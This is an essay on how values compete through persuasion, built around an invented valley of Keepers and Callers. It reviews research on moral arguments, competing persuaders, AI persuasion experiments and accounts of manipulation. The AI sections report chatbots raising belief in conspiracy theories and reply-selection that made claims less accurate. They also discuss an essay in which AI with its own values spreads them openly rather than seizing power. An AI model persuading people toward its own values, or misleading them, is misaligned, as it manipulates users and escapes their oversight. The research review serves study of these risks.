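A value might be unable to match a more persuasive rival because it takes longer to explain. Suppose a Caller can explain the Callers' creed in one evening, while a Keeper needs ten to explain the Keepers' outlook, with its exceptions and long tradition of hard cases. If listeners who hear either explanation in full are equally likely to accept it, a Keeper with the same talent and the same number of free evenings will win a tenth as many converts.

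A shorter message is the obvious remedy, but it can be misunderstood. Sperber argues that people rebuild what they hear, and a newcomer given only a slogan would have to reconstruct the Keepers' whole outlook from it. Someone who joins because of the slogan "Leave people alone" may think it means ignoring a neighbour whose barn is on fire, which the Keepers would find monstrous. Enough recruits of this kind would make the Keepers a large community with a different value.

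Some religions preserve subtle values by teaching children a short catechism and keeping a library of theology for scholars, so subtlety alone doesn't make a value lose. The method depends on newcomers staying long enough to learn the rest, and on people who know the long version keeping some authority over those who know only the short one. Both get harder as recruitment speeds up. If a community doubles in a century, its teachers can probably keep pace, but if it doubles every two years, most members will have learned the creed from someone who joined recently.

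Christiano takes partial comfort from the fact that some changes in values come from deliberation he endorses, in which people change their minds by a process they would approve of if they understood it. Suppose a Keeper argues with friends, reads the Callers' books, thinks about it for a year and decides that people ought to share their way of life after all. The Keepers have lost an adherent, but it's hard to say that anything has gone wrong, and many Keepers would want their own children to be free to do the same. The comfort is only partial because a value can also win people over for reasons that have little to do with such deliberation, as when a neighbour joins after one supper because the message was short.

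### Evidence that content matters

The clearest evidence that content can give a position a lasting advantage comes from Swedish research on moral opinion. Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, start from the idea that an argument succeeds when it appeals to something the listener already values. Surveys suggest that liberals care mainly about harm and fairness, while conservatives give roughly equal weight to these concerns and to authority, loyalty and purity. An argument from fairness can therefore move almost anyone, while an argument from purity moves mostly conservatives. They use a mathematical model to explore how this difference can shift a whole population towards positions that fit liberals' narrower set of values.

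This could happen in a village of 100 liberals and 100 conservatives where half of each group supports a reform. The case for the reform rests on fairness, and the case against it rests on tradition. Only the case for it persuades liberals, so they gradually come to support it. Conservatives find both cases equally persuasive and would stay evenly split if they talked only to one another. But they also talk to liberals, more and more of whom make the case for the reform. Once all the liberals support it, at least three in four villagers do, so conservatives hear the case for it at least three times as often as the case against and gradually come to support it too.

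The Swedish group has tested parts of this. For *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling says that arguments about care and fairness can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the more conservative arguments mostly persuade people who are already conservative. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) had predicted that positions with better support from harm and fairness arguments would gain ground among both groups, and that stronger support would mean faster gains. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, that work covered 74 issues, and positions with stronger links to such arguments were more likely to spread. Support for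 same-sex marriage grew quickly because the case for it rests on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia has moved more slowly because each side has powerful arguments.

An opponent of same-sex marriage in 2000 could have hired better speakers and knocked on more doors, but couldn't have borrowed the fairness argument, because that argument supports same-sex marriage. The opponent could have made a different fairness argument, such as that the law shouldn't force a clergyman to conduct a ceremony he objects to. But a campaign that switches to that argument defends an exemption and no longer defends the belief that marriage has one proper form.

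The evidence is limited because it concerns opinions on particular issues, which change more easily than a person's deepest values, and because incomes, schooling and television were changing over the same decades. Strimling told Nautilus that effective arguments move public opinion only if people use them and are discussing the question.

### Speaking to the listener's values

If arguments work by appealing to what the listener values, people who hold a less popular value might regain some influence by presenting it in the listener's terms. For example, a Keeper could say to a family that prizes its independence, "We will never tell you how to live." Anyone can copy this technique, but it is unclear how much it helps people whose values really differ from the listener's.

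In the ChangeMyView study, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used a language model to judge which of 19 basic values, such as achievement, tradition and concern for humanity, each person expressed or opposed. They then measured how far apart the two people in a conversation were on the values both had addressed. In a sample built from 135 posts, the odds of earning a delta were about a third lower for each standard deviation increase in this gap over the whole conversation. The gap in the opening exchange did not reliably predict who earned a delta.

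They interpret this to mean that successful commenters come to stress what the poster cares about, perhaps without planning to. This may be right, but persuasion could also have produced the agreement. The second measure includes everything the poster wrote up to the end, and someone who has just changed their mind may start to talk like the person who changed it. Successful conversations were also longer, which gave both people more time to find common ground.

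A third measure avoids most of this problem. For 704 commenters, the study compared the values in the poster's opening post with those the commenter usually expressed in other discussions. Commenters whose usual values were closer to the poster's did slightly better, with odds of success about 8% higher per standard deviation. Commenters who departed further from their usual values did no better than those who stayed close to them.

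This evidence is mixed for the argument about copying. Successful persuaders apparently didn't need to sound unlike themselves, so people may be able to present a value in more appealing terms without abandoning it. But a speaker whose values are far from the audience's is slightly less likely to persuade them, and better presentation may not remove that disadvantage. The study is observational, and a delta records a changed opinion on any subject, which seldom means a change in what the person fundamentally values.

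### Whether the advantage favours good values

A liberal can see the drift in Swedish-style models as fairness winning on its merits, while a conservative can see it as the steady loss of things that matter but are hard to argue for. The research does not assess which view is right.

In 2025, a questioner raised a more general doubt with Carlsmith. Bad values might also come with scruples, or with things their holders refuse to destroy, so many of the proposed failures of strategy-stealing could "fall on either side" and hurt good values or bad ones. Carlsmith agreed that there was something "a little cheat-sy" about his framing, because he could pick the rival from all possible value systems. He also saw a reason for hope, since the value that would have won may never arise in practice.

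He did not withdraw the worry altogether. Constraints on lying, cheating and stealing come up in many kinds of contest, and he thinks it is troubling that a good agent would need to be ruthless to keep up, whoever the rival is. This seems right, and it suggests treating willingness to use a method differently from content. Most accounts of goodness include some reluctance to deceive people, frighten them or cut them off from their families. Where such methods work, good values bear most of the disadvantage, though a reputation for honesty can offset some of it.

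Content has no such tendency. Kindness and fair dealing attract people, and a creed that made its members miserable would have trouble keeping them. But flattery, the promise of status and an enemy to blame also attract people. It would be remarkable if every good value were at least as appealing as each of its rivals, so some good values probably lose influence, though good values as a whole could still gain influence.

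### When rivalry brings out the truth

John Milton and John Stuart Mill both argued that truth does well in open debate, and economists have worked out conditions under which it does. An invented example shows how someone can persuade without lying. A family in the valley will send its children to the Callers' school only if it thinks the school is at least 50% likely to be the better one, and it currently puts the chance at 20%. A Caller can commission any test of the school but must let the family see the design and the result. The Caller's best choice is a lenient test that the school always passes if it is better and passes a quarter of the time if it is worse. The school then passes 40% of the time, which is 20% plus a quarter of 80%. After a pass, the family thinks the school is exactly 50% likely to be better, and enrols. The Caller has told no lies, but the family enrols twice as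 often as it would if it knew the truth.

Suppose a Keeper can also commission a test. If the school passes the lenient test, the Keeper has every reason to order a stricter one, because half the time it will show that the school is worse. One side can gain by adding evidence as long as the family remains uncertain, so the family ends up knowing the truth. It enrols exactly when the school is better, which is 20% of the time.

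Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, prove something similar for any number of persuaders with any interests. They show that adding persuaders, stopping them from colluding, or setting their interests further apart can't make the listener less informed overall, because a persuader can add to what the others have shown but can't take it away. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, look at persuaders whose interests are exactly opposed. They find that the whole truth typically comes out in every equilibrium, meaning every situation where no persuader could do better by changing their own test. The persuaders may still hide information that wouldn't affect the decision. In their example, a politician would pass the same strict climate law whether the threat is medium or high, so two rival lobbyists may leave her unsure which it is.

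If values competed in this way, a better value would have little to fear from a cleverer advocate. But the conditions are demanding. Gentzkow and Kamenica list four that their main results require:

- Tests cost nothing, and every persuader can run any test.
- Persuaders can make their tests depend on one another's results.
- No persuader has private information when choosing a test.
- The listener reasons perfectly by the rules of probability and takes in everything at no cost, so nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages.

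Ravindran and Cui do not rely on tests that depend on each other, but they show that competition can leave the listener knowing less if persuaders have only a narrow choice of tests. The same can happen if another persuader joins and the persuaders' interests are not exactly opposed.

Real families have a limited number of evenings, so a recruiter who fills all of them leaves no time to hear competitors. The models' assumptions exclude this possibility.

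Full information can even leave most people worse off when they decide together. Ravindran and Cui describe an election with two candidates and two equally likely states of the world. One voter slightly prefers the first candidate in one state and strongly prefers the second candidate in the other. Another voter has the same preferences with the states swapped, and a third always wants the first candidate. If nobody knows the state, the first two voters both choose the second candidate, who wins. If everyone knows it, one of those two always joins the third voter in choosing the first candidate, who wins instead. On average, the first two voters are better off when nobody knows the state.

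The deeper difficulty is that these models describe how people learn facts, while conversion can also change what people want. The family wants a good school both before and after the persuasion, and only its opinion about which school is good changes. Little reviews five explanations of why a rational listener would heed a known persuader, including common interests and claims that the listener can verify, but these also explain only changes in belief. A family that joins the Callers may come to care more about spreading the faith than about schooling, and it could not have learned whether to make that change by testing the schools.

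Someone who thinks there are moral facts could reply that which values are worth having is just one more unknown, and that rival persuaders will reveal the answer. But the proof relies on persuaders being able to run a test that settles the matter, and it isn't clear what test would settle whether to leave one's neighbours alone.

The models still cover much real persuasion. People often leave a movement because they find out that its leader stole the money or that its prophecy failed, and an opponent who can prove such things has a strong reason to do so. Rivalry therefore protects people best against values that spread through false factual claims, and less when both sides agree on the facts but one way of life is easier to like.

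### From adherents to influence

Adherents tend to bring a value influence, but a shrinking group can hold on to power, as the Keepers do through their land trust and their veto over the water supply. But the trust needs trustees, and if the Callers convert those few people, control of the land may pass to the Callers. Persuading people in key positions can shift a great deal of influence while the number of adherents on each side hardly changes, as happened with Constantine.

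The claim that nothing offsets the effect is the weakest part of the argument, though how weak depends on the size of the advantage. If the Keepers match the Callers' technique and willingness, the Callers' remaining advantage is 0.01. A birth rate that adds one percentage point a year to the Keepers' growth cancels that. If instead one Caller in 200 goes back to the Keepers each year, the Callers level off at half the valley in the growth model. With the full advantage of 0.05, the same rate of leaving stops them only at 90%.

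None of these offsets is sure to help the better side. The Callers could be the side with large families and loyal members. Both creeds could also change beyond recognition in 460 years, so a forecast based on their current content is of very little use.

The premise is easier to defend if the advantage doesn't have to last. If the Callers use a brief majority to pass their unrepealable rule about the water supply, the Keepers won't get the water back by becoming the more persuasive side ten years later.

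## What AI changes about persuasion

For most of history, a value could spread only as fast as its holders could talk, write and set an example. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of that talking and writing. In the valley, the Callers were ahead because they had better technique, more willingness to recruit and a more appealing creed. AI can supply technique to anyone and makes recruiting take very little effort, but it leaves both creeds unchanged. Whether this helps the Keepers depends on which of those three differences put them behind.

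### Cheaper conversations

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid professional canvassers £140 an hour to discuss politics with strangers by text, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Members of the public, paid £12 an hour, still cost nearly £3 per conversation. The AI systems in the same experiments wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which costs pennies to generate. One company can run thousands of these conversations at once.

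AI helps people who wanted to recruit but lacked the time or money. A small charity can now afford to talk to as many people as a large one used to. Keepers who stayed at home only because house calls are tiring can send a chatbot instead. But Keepers who think people should leave their neighbours in peace won't send one, because an uninvited chatbot also disturbs the neighbours. If the Callers make a hundred times as many visits and these Keepers still make none, the gap between them widens.

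Values that take a long time to explain get only part of the benefit of AI. An AI can do the Keepers' ten evenings of explaining for them, but the listener still has to give up ten evenings, compared with one for the Callers' creed.

AI also weakens the link between how many people hold a value and how many hear about it. A rich founder with no followers can now have AI talk to outsiders from the first day, instead of building up missionaries over generations. If these conversations convert 1% of the remaining outsiders each year and every convert stays, a value that starts with 1% of the population reaches 50% in 68 years. It takes about 460 years if people convert only through meeting adherents, as in the growth model with an advantage of 0.01.

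### Expert skill for everyone

In three of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a human or an AI arguing for it, and then rate their agreement again. Nobody told participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings compared with the control group.

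| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
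| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The coaching tool showed them the AI's instructions and what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. The debaters' results were about one point better with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

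The AI normally sent almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers cut its messages to about 55 words and made it wait about a minute and a half before each, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups that made more claims persuaded more, whether they were human or AI. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) think the volume of information explains much of the AI's advantage, but they can't say why volume works. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one that matters to the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

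*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), an earlier and larger study, supports the same conclusion. It analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved British adults about 9 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to offer facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to reframe the issue in moral terms that suit the listener made them less persuasive. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to promote an unpopular value by appealing to what the listener already cares about, at least in a short chat with an AI.

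If both sides had equal access to this skill, a rival would lose the part of its lead that came from technique. In the invented breakdown of the Callers' advantage, technique accounted for 0.01 of the 0.05, so most of the lead would remain. The method may also suit some values better than others. An AI can list plenty of facts in support of a creed that promises better health or less crime, but probably fewer in support of leaving people alone.

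Access may also be unequal. The companies that build the best models can decide which positions they will argue for, so two groups that pay the same price might not get the same help. But it would be hard to keep persuasive AI from anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) took an open model small enough to run on a laptop, added a system for choosing its most persuasive replies, and made it at least as persuasive as one version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

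### Tailoring, repeated contact and testing

Campaigners have long wanted to tailor each message to its recipient, but researching each person and writing to them separately costs too much. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) suggests that language models may remove this obstacle. So far, tailoring has added little persuasive effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their models the participant's own explanation of their views, and in some cases details such as age, gender and party. This increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

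These tests used a few facts about a stranger. An assistant that has discussed someone's work, family and worries with them for years would know much more. If tailoring does become powerful, it will probably favour whoever runs the assistants people already confide in.

An AI can also talk to the same person day after day, which gives that person a chance to learn whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser, usually an AI. Some got an AI that always gave good advice, and others got one that was always wrong. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned how good their adviser was, and followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without the answers, people followed the bad adviser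 48% of the time and the good one 38%.

People aren't told the correct answer after a conversation about how to live. If the result from physics puzzles also holds for values, someone who regularly asks an AI for moral advice may have no way to discover that the advice is bad. This helps values whose bad consequences take years to appear, though it need not favour one value over another in general.

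An AI persuader can also learn from its results much faster than a preacher can. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models with only general conversational training, and by about 0.6 points for models that AI companies had already refined. It also made the open models' claims slightly less accurate, even though no one had instructed them to lie.

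Any group can run such tests, but an honest group can't use all the results. Suppose the Keepers test a thousand versions of their message, and the most successful one falsely says that Keepers live longer. They have to discard it and use the best version they can honestly endorse. A group that cares only about growth can use the most successful version every time. After many rounds, its creed may consist of whatever people most like to hear, and this wouldn't slow its growth even if it troubled the founders.

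### True positions and false ones

Several recent experiments compare how well AI persuades people of true and false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in the size of these effects could be due to chance. GPT-4o with its safeguards produced similar results.

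In a third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but increased it by only 4.6 when arguing in favour. The increase was smaller partly because, in some conversations, the AI began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote.

An honest persuader with a true case lost little or nothing by sticking to accurate claims, while a persuader with a false case lost about two-thirds of the effect. This favors values that forbid their holders to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly found that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive. But even when limited to accurate claims, the AI could make a false theory more believable by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and it could promote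 a bad value in the same way.

Listeners do little to protect themselves from false claims. In the debater experiments, people were about as likely to feel their partner had lied to them whether few or many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, with 123 students, an AI persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76% of the time on the final question, a difference that could be due to chance. Across their experiments, truth helped only when people were already very confident of their answer.

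Costello and colleagues did find that truth has an advantage in what people share. In their fourth experiment, people wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a conspiracy theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by only 8 or 9 points with the two most effective models, and even those increases were uncertain. A belief that people keep to themselves has low memetic fitness, so the effect on sharing may matter more in the long run than the effect on private belief.

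False beliefs were also easy to reverse. When a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately and began by telling people that the first AI had misled them. Outside a laboratory, an opponent's correction usually comes later, and the opponent has to convince people that they were misled.

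### What changes, and for how long

A person can accept a new fact, support a different policy, give money to a cause or come to care about different things. These changes affect a value's influence in different ways, and there is less evidence about the ones later in the list.

Talking to an AI can change people's factual beliefs for months. In earlier experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, and two months later their belief in it was still weaker than before the conversation.

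Choices between candidates are harder to shift than opinions about single issues. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that this raised support for the AI's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect was over 10 points in a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, which may explain the difference. If so, values held since childhood should be even harder to change.

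Behaviour doesn't simply follow opinion. In the fourth of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21p compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for seven years raised it by 7p. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which used real petitions, found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The fact-heavy conversations that change opinions were less effective at getting people to act.

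Feelings towards other people can change quickly and change back. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat with an AI playing a supporter of the other party made people almost 10 points warmer towards that party than a chat about cats and dogs did. Most of the effect was gone within a week.

| What changed | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
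| Policy opinion (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | about 10 points | 36–42% after a month |
| Policy opinion (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Candidate preference (Lin and colleagues) | 2–3 points | about a third after a month |
| Donation from a £1 bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 21p | nothing detectable after 4½ months |
| Warmth towards the other party (*Synthetic Contact with AI*) | 9.75 points | a small part after a week |

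By the later survey, the human persuaders' effect on policy opinion had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. So AI didn't lose a larger share of its effect than people did, even though its listeners had less time to think about each claim.

Most of the loss also seems to come early. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about a seventh remained. The comparison is rough because the two results come from different experiments. Repeated conversations might sustain a larger effect. If each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the total remained by the next, the effect just before each new conversation would rise from about 5 points after the first month to almost 9 within half a year. But a tenth conversation probably adds less than the first, and the effect would fade once the conversations stopped.

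Much less is known about basic values. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to an AI that argued either from moral duties or from the consequences of actions. About 60 people in each group came back after two weeks, and the AI's influence on their moral leanings remained, though the shift towards duty had weakened. The shift towards consequences had not clearly changed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports lasting changes in moral judgement, but only 47 people, mostly in their twenties, completed the follow-up at about two weeks. The best-supported lasting change is a greater willingness to admit one might be wrong. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that this gain had not faded after 14 days.

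These studies show that AI can shift moral judgement for a couple of weeks, which is some reason to think it could change deeper values. But none of the participants became a Caller, and someone can answer a moral dilemma differently and still keep the same religion, friends and ambitions.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the difference between changing what people know and changing what they want. In its game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by deciding which facts to reveal. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program with fixed priorities, so only the right facts could change its choice. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see the target's information and priorities. When it had to find these out by asking, it did no better than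 chance and worse than humans.

The third experiment used real people with their own opinions, so a persuader could succeed by changing what the target cared about as well as by supplying facts. Here o3 outperformed human persuaders, with a clear lead when it could see the target's answers to a few survey questions. An AI can therefore persuade people without being good at working out what they think. But a person's choice of a new proposal doesn't alone show whether they learned a fact or changed their priorities.

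### Shifting values without taking over

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools* that AI could damage society through persuasion before anyone built powerful AI agents. People would use AI to analyse audiences, choose what appears in news feeds and argue through chatbots. He thought the tools would probably improve gradually and that defences would improve too, leaving society only somewhat worse at working out what is true. He still considered this serious, because the same society would have to notice and manage the dangers of more advanced AI.

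People may be able to resist AI persuasion because they have long lived with propaganda and have learned to ignore strangers who want something from them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* offers some evidence for this, reporting that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people saw it as politically biased. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling a message as AI-written makes it less persuasive, so people seem to be more wary of partisan sources than of AI ones.

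The persuasive skill that concerned Kokotajlo has arrived fairly quickly. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. By 2026, AI was beating debating champions. Damage to society is harder to establish, because short experiments can show that AI misleads people but not whether a country has become worse at correcting its mistakes.

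Kokotajlo's argument requires only that people misuse tools. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), an essay in the newsletter world spirit sock stack, Katja Grace instead considers AI systems with unusual values of their own. She points out that human tastes and customs change all the time, so a system cleverer and more eloquent than most people could openly try to change them a little, rather than hide its aims until it could seize power, as many people worry it would. In her example, an AI that likes red vertical stripes near the letter X could design a flag, start a slang word or popularize an emoji. If it talked to billions of people every day, it could take its values for granted in conversation.

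She argues that influence comes in degrees. Controlling 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future, so an AI too weak to take over would often do better to spread its values openly than to gamble on a small chance of total control. AI systems following this strategy would be easy to see, so people would be less likely to face hidden schemers. But strong attempts to change human values might begin earlier than people worried about a takeover would expect.

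The argument is most convincing for customs. Once everybody uses a slang word, people keep using it without further persuasion, so that others will understand them. Widespread adoption does less to sustain deeper values, and Grace limits her claim to cases where superficial changes are enough for the AI. She also says it is not obvious that such changes would be bad. If people enjoy the striped flags, both they and the AI gain. It would be different if the AI wanted people to spend all their time making stripes.

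The claim that 1% of the world is worth 1% of the future is weaker. The Keepers started with half the valley and kept losing ground. A value that holds 1% today could grow, but it could also disappear if a rival recruits better. Grace accepts that long conflicts between values are risky, but replies that someone who starts small also has some chance of ending up with everything. That reply is fair if each value's chance of winning matches its present share, but lasting differences in persuasiveness would make some values' chances smaller than their shares.

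### From a conversation to a convert

AI can change the share of people who hold a value only if people encounter its arguments, pay attention to them, resist the other side's arguments and keep their new view. Suppose a creed has 1,000 adherents in a town of 100,000, and they use AI to invite everyone else to a conversation. If one in ten accepts and one in twenty of those joins, the creed gains about 500 converts. If only a seventh of them stay, matching the share of the effect on policy opinions that remained months later, about 70 converts are left.

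Seventy new members in a year is growth of 7%, faster than the early church on Stark's estimate. To keep growing at 7%, the campaign would have to expand every year, because 70 people is a smaller fraction of a larger membership. The invented numbers are also generous, since it is harder to change how people live than to change their minds about a policy. The growth model's fastest case, an advantage of 0.5 a year, would require 500 lasting converts in the first year, and at the same rates AI would have to talk with about seven in ten people in the town. AI could speed up a well-funded movement considerably, but the experiments give no reason to expect single conversations to produce an advantage of 0.5.

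Exposure is easiest for services people already use. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, whereas a small creed with its own chatbot has to attract users. Attention is harder to judge from the experiments because participants were paid. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Few people who ask a chatbot for practical help, such as a recipe, want a fourteen-minute argument about how to live. A passing remark in the answer they asked for would reach many more of them but presumably persuade each of them less.

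Most of the experiments also had only one persuader. In the town, churches, parents and political parties would use AI too, and someone who talks to the creed's chatbot might then ask another chatbot about the creed. If both sides are equally skilled and get equal time, their efforts may largely cancel out, and the creed would gain mainly from whatever makes its content more appealing. If one company's assistant reaches most of the town, the other side may never get a chance to respond.

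Retention could change the result more than persuasive skill. If six-sevenths of the converts stayed instead of one-seventh, the creed would gain more than 400 people a year with no improvement in its arguments. Researchers have started to study repeated contact, and *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of persuasive AI conversations with 770 Italians over four rounds. Four rounds can't show whether someone will still hold a value in ten years or pass it on to their children. Participants in these experiments went back to the same families and friends after talking to the AI, and nothing in their lives supported the new opinion. A movement could keep many more of the interested people it found with AI if it then introduced them to its members, as the Callers could do at the suppers they already hold.

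## When persuasion becomes a form of fighting

Suppose the Keepers and the Callers sign a treaty promising never to fight each other. A Caller then serves supper guests soup containing a drug that makes them agree with whatever they hear, and forty Keepers convert in one evening. The treaty doesn't mention drugging people, but the Keepers would hardly accept that the Callers had kept their promise. A Caller who honestly explains her creed to a neighbour who asked about it has clearly kept the promise, even if the neighbour converts.

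People fight when they try to get their way by overpowering someone instead of convincing them. A community has little to complain about if its members leave because they heard good arguments, but if a rival group recruits them by drugging their food, it has much the same complaint as the victim of a theft. Anyone who wants values to compete peacefully therefore needs to know which kinds of persuasion count as fighting.

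### From reasons to threats

Suppose a Caller wants a Keeper to send her children to the Callers' school. The table shows five ways of going about it.

| Form of influence | What the Caller does |
|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Shows the mother the school's results and answers her questions |
| Non-rational appeal | Invites her to a candlelit supper where the pupils sing |
| Manipulation | Makes her feel that only a selfish mother would refuse |
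| Deception | Tells her, falsely, that the Keepers' school is about to close |
| Coercion | Threatens to cut off her water unless the children enrol |

These forms overlap, since a speaker can give good reasons in a warm voice and many lies are also manipulative. Coercion is the easiest to tell apart because it changes what a person can choose. The mother who needs water understands her situation and takes the least bad option. Manipulation leaves a person's options alone but, in the philosopher Joseph Raz's words, "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018).

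Non-rational appeals are harder to judge. Candlelight gives nobody a reason to choose a school, but a rule against all such appeals would forbid most hospitality. If every influence other than reasons and threats counted as manipulation, and all manipulation were wrong, argument would be almost the only acceptable way to win people over.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The simplest account of manipulation, that it bypasses reason, is too narrow. Read strictly, it covers hypnosis, and would cover subliminal advertising if that worked as people imagine, but it covers very little of what manipulative people actually do. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it a lot. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum use a broader version, in which manipulation is influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A teenager nagging for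 a new phone is a counterexample, because her parents know what she is doing and why. Broadening the account again to include all non-rational influence makes it too broad, because frightening pictures of the effects of smoking would then count as manipulation, and so would dressing up for a job interview.

Some manipulators need their targets to reason well. A candidate who privately despises religion might quote scripture so that devout voters conclude he is one of them, which works only on voters who can draw that inference.

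A different account, which *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes as the most influential, treats manipulation as trickery. On this view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator regards as the proper standards. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he makes Othello jealous, knowing the jealousy is unfounded. The account doesn't fit emotional blackmail well. A father who says he will never speak to his daughter again if she joins the Callers may mean it. She believes nothing false, and her distress at the thought of losing him is appropriate, but most people would still call the threat manipulative.

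On this version, a preacher who sincerely believes in hell and terrifies a child with it isn't manipulating the child, because he thinks terror is the right response. For other philosophers, it depends on whether the belief or emotion really is faulty, and so on whether hell exists. Neither version would help Keepers and Callers agree on rules. Michael Klenk's proposal is more useful here. He thinks manipulators are negligent, meaning that they don't care whether their method shows the other person any reason to do what they want. That describes a preacher who would use terror whether or not hell exists, and it could also describe a machine trained only to win agreement.

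A third group of philosophers connects manipulation with pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms with her. On this account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves so much that nobody could reasonably resist. But not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him, without threatening him or wearing him down. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

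Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Someone who gives in to nagging acts against their own better judgment, which is a mistake even if they believe nothing false. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will work. He thinks cases resemble one another to varying degrees and are united by the idea of operating a person like a machine. Anne Barnhill thinks that, for many purposes, people should identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem.

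### Five tests for fighting

Barnhill's advice suits the treaty because much manipulation isn't fighting. The teenager who wants a phone, for example, isn't fighting her parents. Five features might show that persuasion has become an attack.

One explanation is that persuasion becomes a form of fighting when it bypasses the listener's judgment. This explains what was wrong with the soup, but it doesn't fit every case. A swindler who shows an investor forged accounts wants the investor to study them and draw the obvious conclusion, so the swindler corrupts the information and leaves the investor's judgment working. A mother's lullaby does bypass her baby's judgment, but nobody objects to it.

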